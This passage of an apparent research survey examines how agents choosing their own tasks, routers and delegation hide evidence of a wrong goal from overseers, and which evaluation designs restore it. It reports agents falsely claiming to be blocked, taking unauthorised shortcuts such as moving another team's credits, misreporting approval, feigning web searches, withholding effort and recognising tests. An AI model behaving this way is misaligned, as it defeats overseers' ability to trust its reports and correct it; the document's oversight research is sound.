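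## What is lost when agents and routers decide who does which task?

A model's task preferences affect its work only if it gets to choose. In practice, an agent may pick its next job from a backlog, a lead agent may hand out parts of a larger job, or a router may send each request to a model or a person. These arrangements differ in what drives the choice, but in each, people mostly see how the chosen option turned out, not how the alternatives would have done.

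### Backlogs, delegation and routing

Repo Assist is an agent that helps maintain software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to slides from GitHub (2026), it runs on a schedule and selects two tasks each time, such as labelling reported issues or improving tests, and a human maintainer reviews the results. In *Adding Weighted Task Selection to a GitHub Agentic Workflow*, Syme (2026) argues that an assistant like this should weight its choice by the state of the project instead of taking each kind of task in turn. When many issues have no label, it labels them, and when the backlog is clear, it does more engineering.

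A rule like this doesn't depend on how well the agent did before, so it is less likely to hide a wrong goal than a rule that favours past successes. It may also work against avoidance, because a pile of neglected tasks gets more weight as it grows. But if the agent decides which tasks to take from the pile, it can still leave the same ones until last.

When a lead agent delegates work, the choice of who does each task depends on its judgement. GitHub's slides show an orchestrator that filters and prioritises work across many projects and sends it to other agents. Developers see what the chosen agents produced, but not how another agent would have done the same job, and they may not see the work that the orchestrator filtered out.

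A router may assign requests using fixed rules, predicted difficulty or a model's confidence, and the recorded result comes from the model that received the request. Security can also affect which tasks agents take. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* recommends that agents that change code act only on content from trusted authors. This protects the project from malicious instructions, but the agents' ordinary work then provides little evidence of how they would respond to such instructions.

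### A better record from the same model

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes *full information*, which reveals how every available choice would have turned out, from *bandit feedback*, a form of *partial feedback* that reveals only the result of the chosen one. Bandit feedback can make a model look better even when the model has not changed.

Suppose a company's model handles 1,000 customer-support tickets. It deals acceptably with 99% of the 950 ordinary ones and 40% of the 50 ambiguous ones. The company then starts sending 45 of the ambiguous tickets to people.

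| | Model handles every ticket | People handle 45 ambiguous tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tickets handled by the model | 950 | 950 |
| Ambiguous tickets handled by the model | 50 | 5 |
| Expected acceptable results from the model | 960.5 | 942.5 |
| Model's recorded success rate | 96.05% | 98.7% |

The model's ability has not changed, but its recorded failure rate has fallen by two thirds because it now gets fewer of the tickets it handles badly.

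The ambiguous tickets might also be the ones that would reveal a wrong goal. Suppose the model has learned to close tickets instead of solving customers' problems. On an ordinary ticket, both goals lead to the same answer. On an ambiguous one, the model should ask the customer what they mean, but a guess closes the ticket sooner. Routing has cut the share of ambiguous tickets in the model's work from 5% to about 0.5%. An overseer who samples that work at random would now need to check about 570 tickets, up from about 60, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambiguous ticket.

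The five remaining tickets are also weak evidence of how the model handles ambiguity. If its true success rate is 40%, the model has about a 32% chance of handling most of the five acceptably, compared with about a 6% chance of handling most of the original 50 acceptably. The five may be unusually easy if the router kept them with the model because it was confident about them. Even a clearly measured 40% success rate would not show that the model has a wrong goal, since ambiguous tickets might be hard for it.

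The records also make it hard to compare the model with the people. Suppose the people handle 90% of their ambiguous tickets acceptably. Their recorded rate is lower than the model's 98.7%, even though they are more than twice as good as the model at the tickets they receive. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this problem in the logs used to train routers, where past decisions about who got which request distort the observed results.

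### Why the routing is still worthwhile

If the people handle 90% of those 45 tickets acceptably, the company can expect about 17 bad results per 1,000 tickets instead of about 40. Keeping the ambiguous tickets with the model just to collect evidence would harm about 22 more customers.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a model working alone gave the right answer 67.8% of the time. When it could pass questions to an expert who dealt with each one immediately, users got the right answer 99.4% of the time. This gain is a best case, because the simulated expert never made mistakes.

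The lost evidence matters when the model later gets the kinds of tickets it had not been handling. The company might cut its support staff, or another team might adopt the model because of its 98.7% success rate. That rate implies about 13 bad results per 1,000 tickets, but on the original mix there would be about 40. If the new team used the model only for ambiguous tickets, there would be 600. Assigning a few ambiguous tickets at random would preserve some of this evidence.

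The company could also have the model draft an answer to every ticket, including those that go to people. Someone could then compare the draft with what the person did, so the company would still learn how the model performs on those tickets.

### When a router learns from its own choices

In the router that Saketos and colleagues study, a language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The router then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert, whose reply shows whether the model was right. If the router accepts the answer, nobody checks it. Evidence is therefore missing for the questions the model keeps, whereas in the ticket example it was missing for the ones it gave up.

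The router has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an expert review, so, ignoring the penalty for waiting, a review is worthwhile if the model has less than a 75% chance of being right. Suppose the model's answers at some confidence level are right half the time, but the first one the expert reviews happens to be right. A greedy router, which relies on its average so far, then estimates an accuracy of 100% and accepts every later answer at that level without review, so it never corrects the estimate.

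This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because good early results stop the checking and leave the router too optimistic.

Saketos and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100,000 questions for each of nine combinations of model and question set. They measured each router's extra cost compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the model's accuracy at every confidence level. Their own two methods are cautious, using a low estimate of the model's accuracy that rises as reviews provide evidence that the model does better. The table gives the average extra cost for two of the combinations, with the better of the two cautious methods.

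| Router | Mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medical questions, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model's confidence as its accuracy | 102 | 2,579 |
| Greedy | 1,141 | 2,237 |
| Cautious | 115 | 40 |

Using the model's confidence scores without adjustment worked well on the mathematics questions because the scores happened to be nearly accurate. On the medical questions, they were poor predictors of whether an answer was right.

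The greedy router's results depended on luck more than the averages show. On the mathematics questions, it sent between 15% and 31% of questions to the expert, depending on the run, and its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658. In all nine combinations, the runs with fewer reviews tended to cost more, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. An operator could easily conclude the opposite, because the cost of a wrong answer goes unrecorded when the router accepts it, so the runs with the fewest reviews would tend to appear to have the lowest cost.

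In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of routing questions among seven language models. The aim was to pick the fastest model that would answer correctly. They trained the routers either on every model's result for each question or on the result of one model chosen at random. Routers trained on single results were 24.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but they picked much slower models. Li and colleagues explain that a router that never sees two models' results on the same question can't tell whether the faster one would also have been right.

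One router, Avenger, ended up sending every question to the largest model. Its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 89.1%, but it picked the fastest correct model for only 9.1% of questions, down from 32.4%. Users who don't mind waiting might prefer this trade-off. But a deployed router that settles on one model stops producing evidence about the other six, so its results wouldn't show whether any of them had improved.

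Li and colleagues also had routers collect their own training data over five rounds. Most barely improved. The exception was BaRP, a router that tries different models during training, whose combined score for accuracy and speed rose from 0.294 to 0.320. The researchers attribute the other routers' flat scores to training on their own past decisions, which reinforced their blind spots, and warn that a router could serve some groups of users worse "without operators noticing". The flat scores fit this explanation but don't establish it.

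*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BaRP, had reported much stronger results. On familiar kinds of question, BaRP scored 73.6%, compared with 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's results. Across all the paper's tests, it cost half as much to run as that router. During training, BaRP received only the chosen model's result at each step, but it went through the questions 100 times and could pick a different model each time. It could therefore receive several models' results on the same question, which a deployed router normally can't. After training, it always picks the model it rates highest, so it stops exploring when real use begins.

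### False beliefs in agents' notes

An agent that keeps notes can also cut itself off from evidence. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

One agent wrote that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Placing a few blocks carefully would have shown that this was false, but the note steered the agent away from trying. The researchers later asked it to build the tallest tower it could, in five one-hour runs with all its notes and five with every mention of this belief erased. It built significantly taller towers without the belief. This is only one agent, but the researchers changed nothing except its notes, so the belief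 very likely caused the difference.

A false note doesn't always stop an agent for good. Another agent had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created new blocks. Erasing all the notes would be a poor remedy, because most of them were useful. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on making blocks with the rock, the average number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two.

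*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines how such errors get into notes. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent wrongly blames the order of its steps and saves a note advising a retry in a different order.

In a set of customer-service tasks, 22% of the lessons that agents drew from their own attempts endorsed an error in this way. The figure was 5% when two agents built on different models attempted each task, another model drew lessons from their attempts, and both agents had to approve each lesson. In a separate check, requiring both approvals removed 88% of the incorrect lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Removing or correcting false lessons made agents less likely to repeat the error.

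Deleting a false rule may not be enough, because the agent's records still contain the actions it took while following the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent looking for lessons in those records may infer the same rule again. They propose keeping the records but writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This did better than three other memory designs in eight of nine comparisons. However, their method also learns which kind of guidance to write, so the improvement may not come from discarding old rules. False notes can also accumulate without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent added to its notes in good faith, based on what it had read in them, and the notes became 99% false.

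### Rules against skipping work

In *Eliminating False Blockers* (2025), a coding agent named Bob describes a similar chain of errors in its own task selection. In one session, it found a task that was 92% complete and ready to continue, but stopped because it had used 14 tool calls and believed the limit was 10. That limit applied only to choosing a task, and Bob still had most of its budget for doing the work. Three later sessions also ended without progress. In each, Bob cited an earlier session as justification and skipped the list that contained the unfinished task.

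Bob's creator, Erik Bjäreholt, noticed that the agent kept reporting obstacles. New rules require Bob to check its work queue, direct requests and the full task list before reporting that it is blocked. They also list excuses that don't count, such as "requires deep work" or that an earlier session has already investigated. Bjäreholt could see the problem because the sessions produced nothing. If Bob had done some other useful task each time, the neglected task would have been much easier to miss.

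*CASCADE* describes a later version of Bob's selection rule that addresses that kind of neglect. Bob looks first for work in progress, then for backlog tasks that are ready to start, and finally for ways to improve itself. If one category of work has dominated recent sessions, the rule can forbid Bob from choosing that category again, even if it contains the highest-scoring task. The rule can also make Bob try a rarely used model. The share of sessions without any work fell from about 16% to 1%, but Bob's tools and instructions also changed over the same period, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

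The rule still relies on accurate notes about which tasks are blocked. A task marked as waiting for someone can stay out of the selection long after the obstacle is gone because nobody reopens it. Rotating between categories also corrects only the neglect that the categories capture. An agent could avoid every task in every category that required telling a maintainer their design was flawed, and its workload would still look balanced.

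## What can be inferred from results on self-chosen tasks?

An overseer who sees only the tasks an agent picked is much like an examiner who lets candidates choose their questions. Examiners have offered such choices since at least 1858, when an Oxford exam set far more questions than anyone had to answer (Patterson, 2013, *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*). The usual argument for choice is that it is fairer, because teachers cover different topics and students shouldn't lose marks for what their teacher left out.

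The drawback is that candidates who choose different questions have taken different exams. Suppose one student scores 7 out of 10 on an essay about acids and another scores 7 on an essay about radioactive decay. They did equally well only if the two questions were equally hard. The average score on each question can't show whether they were, because a different group of students answered each one.

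*On Giving Test Takers a Choice among Constructive Response Items* (Wang, 1999) analysed the choices of 18,462 students among five chemistry essays. The more popular essays had lower average scores. They may have been harder, or they may have attracted weaker students. Patterson mentions a third possibility from another study, whose author suspected that graders became harsher after reading so many essays on the same topic.

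### Students who answered everything

*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) reports an experiment on how candidates would have done on the questions they passed over. In it, 213 high-school students who took the Advanced Placement Chemistry exam, a college-level exam in the United States, chose among several multiple-choice questions and then had to answer all of them.

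*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes a pair of questions, one much harder than the other. Only 20% of the students preferred the harder question, and they chose badly, because they did far better on the easier one. The students who preferred the easier question did better on both questions than those who preferred the harder one.

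If the students had answered only the questions they preferred, the harder question would have looked harder than it was, because weaker students chose it, and the easier one would have looked easier than it was. No one could have detected either distortion from those scores.

Thissen and colleagues conclude that "allowing choice while having fair tests is only possible when it is unnecessary". If the questions are equally hard for everyone, candidates gain nothing by choosing. Otherwise, a fair adjustment depends on answers they never gave. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, add that no statistical adjustment can make portfolios comparable, because there can be as many versions of the exam as there are candidates. An agent that picks its own tasks has a work history that is a portfolio in this sense.

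Choice doesn't always distort results much. Patterson describes a writing experiment in which people who chose their essay prompt scored only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than people who were assigned the same prompt. The prompts all tested the same general skill, so the choice mattered little. By contrast, Patterson argues that a medical licensing exam shouldn't let candidates choose between stitching a wound and drawing blood, because the job requires both. An AI system that will eventually face every kind of task is more like the medical candidates than the essay writers.

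### Missing not at random

Statisticians treat unanswered questions as missing data. Write $X$ for what the record shows about a task, $A=1$ if the system attempts it, and $Y$ for the result the system gets or would have got. Results are *missing at random* if

$$P(A=1\mid X,Y)=P(A=1\mid X),$$

which means that among tasks that look the same in the record, the attempted ones would have gone no better or worse than the others. Otherwise the results are *missing not at random*.

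In the customer-support example, suppose the record marks each ticket as ordinary or ambiguous, and a lottery decides which five ambiguous tickets stay with the model. The other 45 results are missing at random. If the router instead leaves the model the five that look easiest, and nobody records how easy they looked, the other results are missing not at random, and the model's results on those five will overstate how well it handles ambiguous tickets.

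Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, show that the standard statistical models of exams require that, given the answers on record, a candidate's choices do not depend on their ability or on how they would have answered the skipped questions. The chemistry students' choices did not meet this requirement. Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 candidates who answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one question from each of 75 pairs. Pena and colleagues report that when the candidates could tell which questions they were likely to get right, the standard model underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory questions too. Letting candidates choose questions in one part of an exam can therefore distort conclusions about the compulsory part.

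A single AI system is in some ways easier to analyse than a group of students. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) considers an image-recognition service with a free version that may decline to classify a picture and a paid version that never declines. The customer wants to know the paid version's score but sees only the free version's answers. Choe and colleagues show that if the test pictures are new to the system, the results are missing at random, because the system has no access to the correct labels when it decides whether to answer.

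That argument treats the system's answer to a given picture as fixed. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and it may start on a task before deciding whether to take it. Suppose it drafts a solution, then submits it if the draft is good and declines the task if the draft goes badly. Its record will then make it look more capable than it is, even if the log identifies every task exactly.

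### Weighting each result by its propensity

If the selection rule includes some randomness that has nothing to do with the result, and someone recorded each task's propensity, it is possible to undo the selection. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the system would fail task $i$ and 0 if it would succeed, let $A_i$ be 1 if the system attempts it, and let $p_i$ be its propensity. With $N$ tasks available, the estimated failure rate over all of them is

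$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_iY_i}{p_i}.$$

A task with a propensity of 0.05 appears in the record one time in twenty, so its result counts twenty times when it does appear. On average, the extra weight makes up for the times the task is missing.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are distinguishing. The system fails 2% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the distinguishing ones.

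| | Ordinary | Distinguishing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks available | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tasks the system would fail | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Propensity of each task | 0.5 | 0.05 | |
| Expected attempts | 450 | 5 | 455 |
| Expected failures on record | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Weight of each failure | 2 | 20 | |
| Weighted failures | 18 | 60 | 78 |

The raw record shows 12 failures in 455 attempts, or 2.6%. Weighting recovers the true rate of 7.8%.

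The result is much less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because most of it rests on three failures. A fourth would raise the estimate by two percentage points. If the system's attempts are independent of one another, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

which gives a standard error of 3.4 points here. Assigning 455 tasks at random would give one of about 0.9.

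Now suppose that the propensity of each distinguishing task is 0.005. Each recorded failure then counts as 200. About 74% of the time, the record contains no failure on a distinguishing task, and the estimate is around 1.8%. About 22% of the time, it contains exactly one, and the estimate rises to around 22%. The estimate is still right on average, but an overseer has only one record, and the estimate from that record will probably be far too low.

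Dropping such rare picks altogether can reduce the average squared error, but it leaves out the failures the overseer most needs to know about. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to collect data under one selection rule to evaluate another, shows that giving an option no chance at all can produce a smaller average squared error than giving it a tiny chance. That would be true here, because with a propensity of 0.005 the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 11 points, while ignoring the distinguishing tasks makes the estimate wrong by only 6. However, the estimate would then be wrong in the same direction every time. The paper warns that this kind of optimization defeats the purpose of the evaluation.

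The overseer also needs accurate propensities. A program that picks tasks by lottery can log them exactly. For a language model, the overseer would have to estimate them by offering the same choice many times and counting how often the model takes each task. If the true propensity is 0.05 and the overseer's estimate is 0.1, each failure on a distinguishing task counts half as much as it should, and the estimated failure rate falls from 7.8% to 4.8%.

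### Tasks with no chance of being picked

Weighting fails completely when a propensity is zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) states that an unbiased estimate of any selection rule requires every option to have some chance of being chosen in every situation. When this requirement isn't met, the size of the error is what the untried options would have contributed to the average, according to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021).

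In the example, a system that never attempts distinguishing tasks would get a weighted failure rate of 1.8%. This leaves out six percentage points, because 10% of tasks are distinguishing and the system would fail 60% of them. Its record would look the same if it would have passed them all. Choe and colleagues write that a classifier that always declines certain inputs "can perform arbitrarily poorly" on them.

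A partial remedy exists for rules with a sharp cut-off. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses the fact that a rule with no randomness may still make different choices in nearly identical situations. Suppose a router keeps a question if the model's confidence is above 75% and otherwise sends it to a person. Questions at 76% and 74% are probably alike, so the model's results at 76% are a fair guide to how it would do at 74%, though they reveal little about how it would do at 20%.

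Another approach is to predict the missing results from tasks that everyone must do. *Estimating Scores for an Optional Test Section* (Allen, Holland and Thayer, 1994) uses a compulsory part of an exam to estimate the distribution of scores on an optional part. This can work well for ability, since a student who is good at compulsory chemistry is probably good at optional chemistry too. It would work badly for a wrong goal unless the compulsory part included some tasks that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one.

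### What the record can still rule out

Even without any assumption about the skipped tasks, the record puts limits on the overall failure rate. At best the system would have passed all of the skipped tasks, and at worst it would have failed all of them. If it attempts a share $a$ of the tasks and fails a share $f$ of those, the overall failure rate $F$ satisfies

$$af\;\le\;F\;\le\;af+(1-a).$$

If a system attempts 80% of tasks and fails 2% of those, its failure rate across all tasks is between 1.6% and 21.6%, depending on how it would have done on the tasks it skipped. The width of this range equals the share of tasks skipped, so collecting more results under the same selection rule would not narrow it.

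*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls this situation *partial identification*, meaning that the data and credible assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. Such ranges are often unpopular. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran applied the idea to surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned it because the ranges were often very conservative.

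Assumptions can narrow the range, and writing them down shows how much each one narrows it. If the overseer assumes that the system would fail skipped tasks at least as often as attempted ones, the lower limit rises from 1.6% to 2%. If the overseer also assumes that it would fail them at most ten times as often, the upper limit falls from 21.6% to 5.6%. An overseer who reports only "2%" is assuming that the system would do exactly as well on the tasks it skipped, which is the least believable assumption when the system chooses its own tasks. Manski calls this use of untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation".

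The range may be enough for a decision. An operator who can tolerate a 25% failure rate can go ahead, and one who can tolerate only 1% already knows the system isn't good enough.

However, the range is usually close to useless for the rare tasks that would expose a wrong goal. After the company in the customer-support example starts routing ambiguous tickets to people, the model handles 955 of 1,000 tickets and fails about 12.5 of them. Its failure rate on the full set is therefore between about 1.3% and 5.8%, a fairly informative range that includes the true figure of 3.95%. But the model handles only five of the 50 ambiguous tickets. If it fails three of those, its failure rate on all 50 could be anything from 6% to 96%.

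### Choices as evidence

Even when answers are missing, a candidate's choice of which questions to skip is evidence of ability. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) found that the questions a candidate chose can indicate proficiency, perhaps as reliably as graded answers. In the chemistry experiment, for example, students who preferred the harder question were probably weaker. Thissen and Wainer recommend encouraging candidates to record their choices before they start, so that graders have this information even if the candidates never answer.

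Other results suggest caution. In the national essay data, Wang found that students of nearly all ability levels chose similarly, and that the order of the essays seemed to affect their choices. *Understanding Psychological Processes That Underlie Examinees' Choices of Constructed Response Items* (Wang, 1996), a follow-up with 680 students in Hawaii, found that an essay's perceived difficulty accurately predicted its popularity. These students' choices closely matched the national pattern, which Wang attributed to shared curricula and textbooks.

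Language models may tend to avoid the same tasks. The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* largely agreed on which kinds of question to avoid, and many models learn from similar data. If all the models avoid the same tasks, that avoidance can't show that one model in particular has a wrong goal, although they could all have the same wrong goal.

How strongly a log of declined tasks points to a wrong goal depends on how often a system with the right goal would have declined the same tasks. By Bayes' rule,

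$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{log})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{log})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{log}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{log}\mid\text{right})}.$$

Suppose a model that seeks approval passes over a question with an unwelcome answer 86% of the time when an ordinary question is available. If an honest model would choose between the two at random, seeing a model pass over the unwelcome question once multiplies the odds that it has a wrong goal by about 1.7. But if an honest model would also rather avoid giving bad news, and passes over the question 80% of the time, the same choice multiplies the odds by only about 1.08. The overseer usually doesn't know whether an honest model's rate is closer to 50% or 80%, and can't find out from a longer log of the same kind.

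### Innocent reasons to decline

The most obvious innocent reason for avoiding a task is that it is too difficult. *I-CALM* (2026) tests for this by letting a model decline a factual question and then requiring its best guess. If most of these guesses are wrong, the model was declining questions it couldn't answer, but if many are right, it had some other reason to decline. When the concern is a wrong goal, failure on a required task is harder to interpret, because a lack of skill would also cause it. The way the system fails can help separate the two. A mouse that blunders into walls lacks skill, while one that runs straight to an empty corner may be pursuing the wrong goal.

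A model may also simply decline often. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist, where declining is the right response. The models that declined most often, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so their good results may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. A log of declined tasks should likewise be compared with how often the system declines ordinary tasks.

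Paired tasks that differ in only one respect can separate the reasons more clearly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, one with the correct answer and one with another wrong answer in its place. Models could decline either version. The question itself was the same in both, so its difficulty or subject couldn't explain why a model declined one version more often.

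An overseer could build similar pairs of requests to investigate a suspected wrong goal. For example, two requests could ask the model to review business plans of the same length and level of detail, only one of which has a fatal flaw. If the model declined to review the flawed plan much more often, the effort required would be an unlikely explanation. The overseer would need a separate comparison to test for sensible caution, since designers want a model to decline some dangerous requests.

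No known study has tested whether logs of declined tasks can reveal a wrong goal in AI agents. Such logs may be most useful for deciding which tasks to examine. Suppose 1% of tasks are distinguishing, and the system declines half of those but only 5% of ordinary tasks. Distinguishing tasks then make up about 0.5% of the tasks it attempts but 9% of those it declines. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one distinguishing task would have to examine about 565 attempted tasks, 300 tasks drawn at random from everything on offer, or 32 declined tasks. Searching the declined tasks is possible only if someone has kept a record of them.

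## Which evaluation designs take the choice away from the system?

An overseer who can't rely on a system's choice of tasks can choose some of the tasks instead. The simplest way is to write a fixed list of tasks, give every task to every system, and score all the results, including refusals. Each listed task then has a propensity of 1, so the overseer doesn't have to guess how the system would have done on tasks it skipped.

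### A fixed set of assigned tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used this design in *Instrumental Choices* to measure how often agents take forbidden shortcuts to complete a task. They wrote seven tasks for agents that work through a computer terminal. In one, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent should scale back services, request an extension and record the decision, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

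Each job had eight versions, which differed in conditions such as whether someone was watching, whether the rules were clear and whether the official route worked. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the versions. Ten models each attempted all 56 combinations of job and version three times, for 1,680 runs. Programs inspected the files and services the agents left behind, so the scores didn't depend on the agents' own accounts.

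The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. Describing the job as critical made no difference. According to the web explainer for *Instrumental Choices*, monitoring raised the rate by one percentage point, or only about two runs.

Much of this could have stayed hidden if the agents had been free to decline jobs. If they had turned down every job with a blocked official route and otherwise behaved the same, the record would contain 49 shortcuts in 1,470 runs (3.3%), and the 17.6% rate on blocked jobs would not appear.

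Assigned tests take a lot of work to write, and they cover only the failures their writers thought of. They also tend to have few runs per condition. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, but each met a blocked route in only 21 runs. A model that took the shortcut in 13% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 21 independent runs.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI reports that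 awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts. This figure isn't directly comparable, because nobody asked those agents whether they were being tested, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Realistic scenarios probably help, but they don't rule out test awareness.

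### Choices within an assigned task

Assigning a task removes only the choice of task. The system can still decide how to interpret it, how much work to put in, when to stop and whether to refuse.

In one blocked version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A score that counted only finished jobs would have favoured GLM-5.1. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore recorded completion and shortcuts separately. They also found that some final reports didn't match what the agent had done. One said finance had approved an unauthorised transfer.

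*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also attempt an assigned task without doing it as well as it could. The study added short messages to tasks, including one that described the task as probably too difficult and effort as pointless. Messages like this made the answers shorter and lowered the scores that another language model gave them for effort and quality. The five models tested are old by now, and a discouraging message is not the same as a task the model would have declined.

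If an evaluation excludes refused tasks, the system can still choose which tasks it is scored on by refusing the others. Suppose it refuses 20 of 300 assigned tasks and fails 6 of the other 280. Its failure rate is 2.1% if the refusals are excluded and 8.7% if they count as failures. Some refusals may be correct, so an overseer should examine them instead of automatically choosing either figure.

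### Random assignment of live tasks

Assigning real tasks at random can show how a system handles work that the writers of a fixed list didn't imagine. As each task arrives, a program assigns it to the system with a probability of 5%, and the system has to attempt any task it is assigned. It still chooses among the remaining tasks.

Suppose 6,000 tasks arrive in a year and 1% of them are distinguishing. The lottery assigns about 300 tasks, including about three distinguishing ones, and by the earlier exposure arithmetic it has about a 5% chance of including none. If the system chooses its own tasks and is a tenth as likely to pick each distinguishing task as an ordinary one, even 1,000 self-chosen tasks have a 36% chance of including none.

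Drawing a distinguishing task reveals a wrong goal only if the system fails the task and somebody notices. In the table, we assume that the system fails 60% of distinguishing tasks and that reviewers notice half of those failures.

| Tasks assigned | Chance of drawing no distinguishing task | Chance of no failure on one | Chance that reviewers notice no such failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (1%) | 55% | 70% | 83% |
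| 300 (5%) | 5% | 16% | 41% |
| 600 (10%) | 0.2% | 3% | 16% |
| 1,200 (20%) | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 3% |

Better reviewing can therefore help as much as a larger lottery. But if only 0.1% of tasks are distinguishing, a 95% chance of drawing at least one would require assigning about 3,000 tasks, half of all the work.

The lottery also measures how much the system's choices improve its record. In the earlier example, the system failed 2.6% of the tasks it chose but would have failed 7.8% of all tasks. A random sample of 300 tasks would estimate the 7.8% figure with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and it would avoid the large weights that propensity weighting gives to rare picks.

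The drawback is that some work, such as the ambiguous support tickets in the earlier example, goes to a system that does it badly. A person can check each answer before it goes out, but some actions are hard to hold for review. An agent that manages a live server may cause an outage before anyone checks its work.

### Replaying real work offline

Williams and colleagues face the same problem before releasing a model. They point out that letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harms they want to predict. Instead, they draw user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

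The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers compared its random sample with OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The usual tests did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as evaluations 5.12% of the time, close to the rate for real conversations.

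The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the actual product.

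Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the results of an agent's tool calls. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model compared simulated sessions with real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

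OpenAI argues that this method's coverage grows with computing power rather than with the effort of writing tests by hand. That makes it attractive for finding common failures, but it can still miss rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

In replay, the new model can't pick its conversations, but it writes only one reply in each, so the test also doesn't show which job an agent would take up next or which it would leave in a backlog.

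### Asking for a choice and assigning both tasks

An overseer can use an experiment design called "answer two, choose one" to collect evidence about both what a system would skip and how well it does on average.

In *Choice Item Response Theory*, Culpepper and Balamuta (2025) provide data from a version with 252 participants and 30 spatial-reasoning questions, arranged in pairs of one easier and one harder question. According to the *Package Overview* for their software, participants answered both questions separately, then picked the one they believed they had got right. The harder question was worth 12 to 16 points and the easier one 4 to 6. The experiment recorded 3,780 choices and the answers to both questions in every pair.

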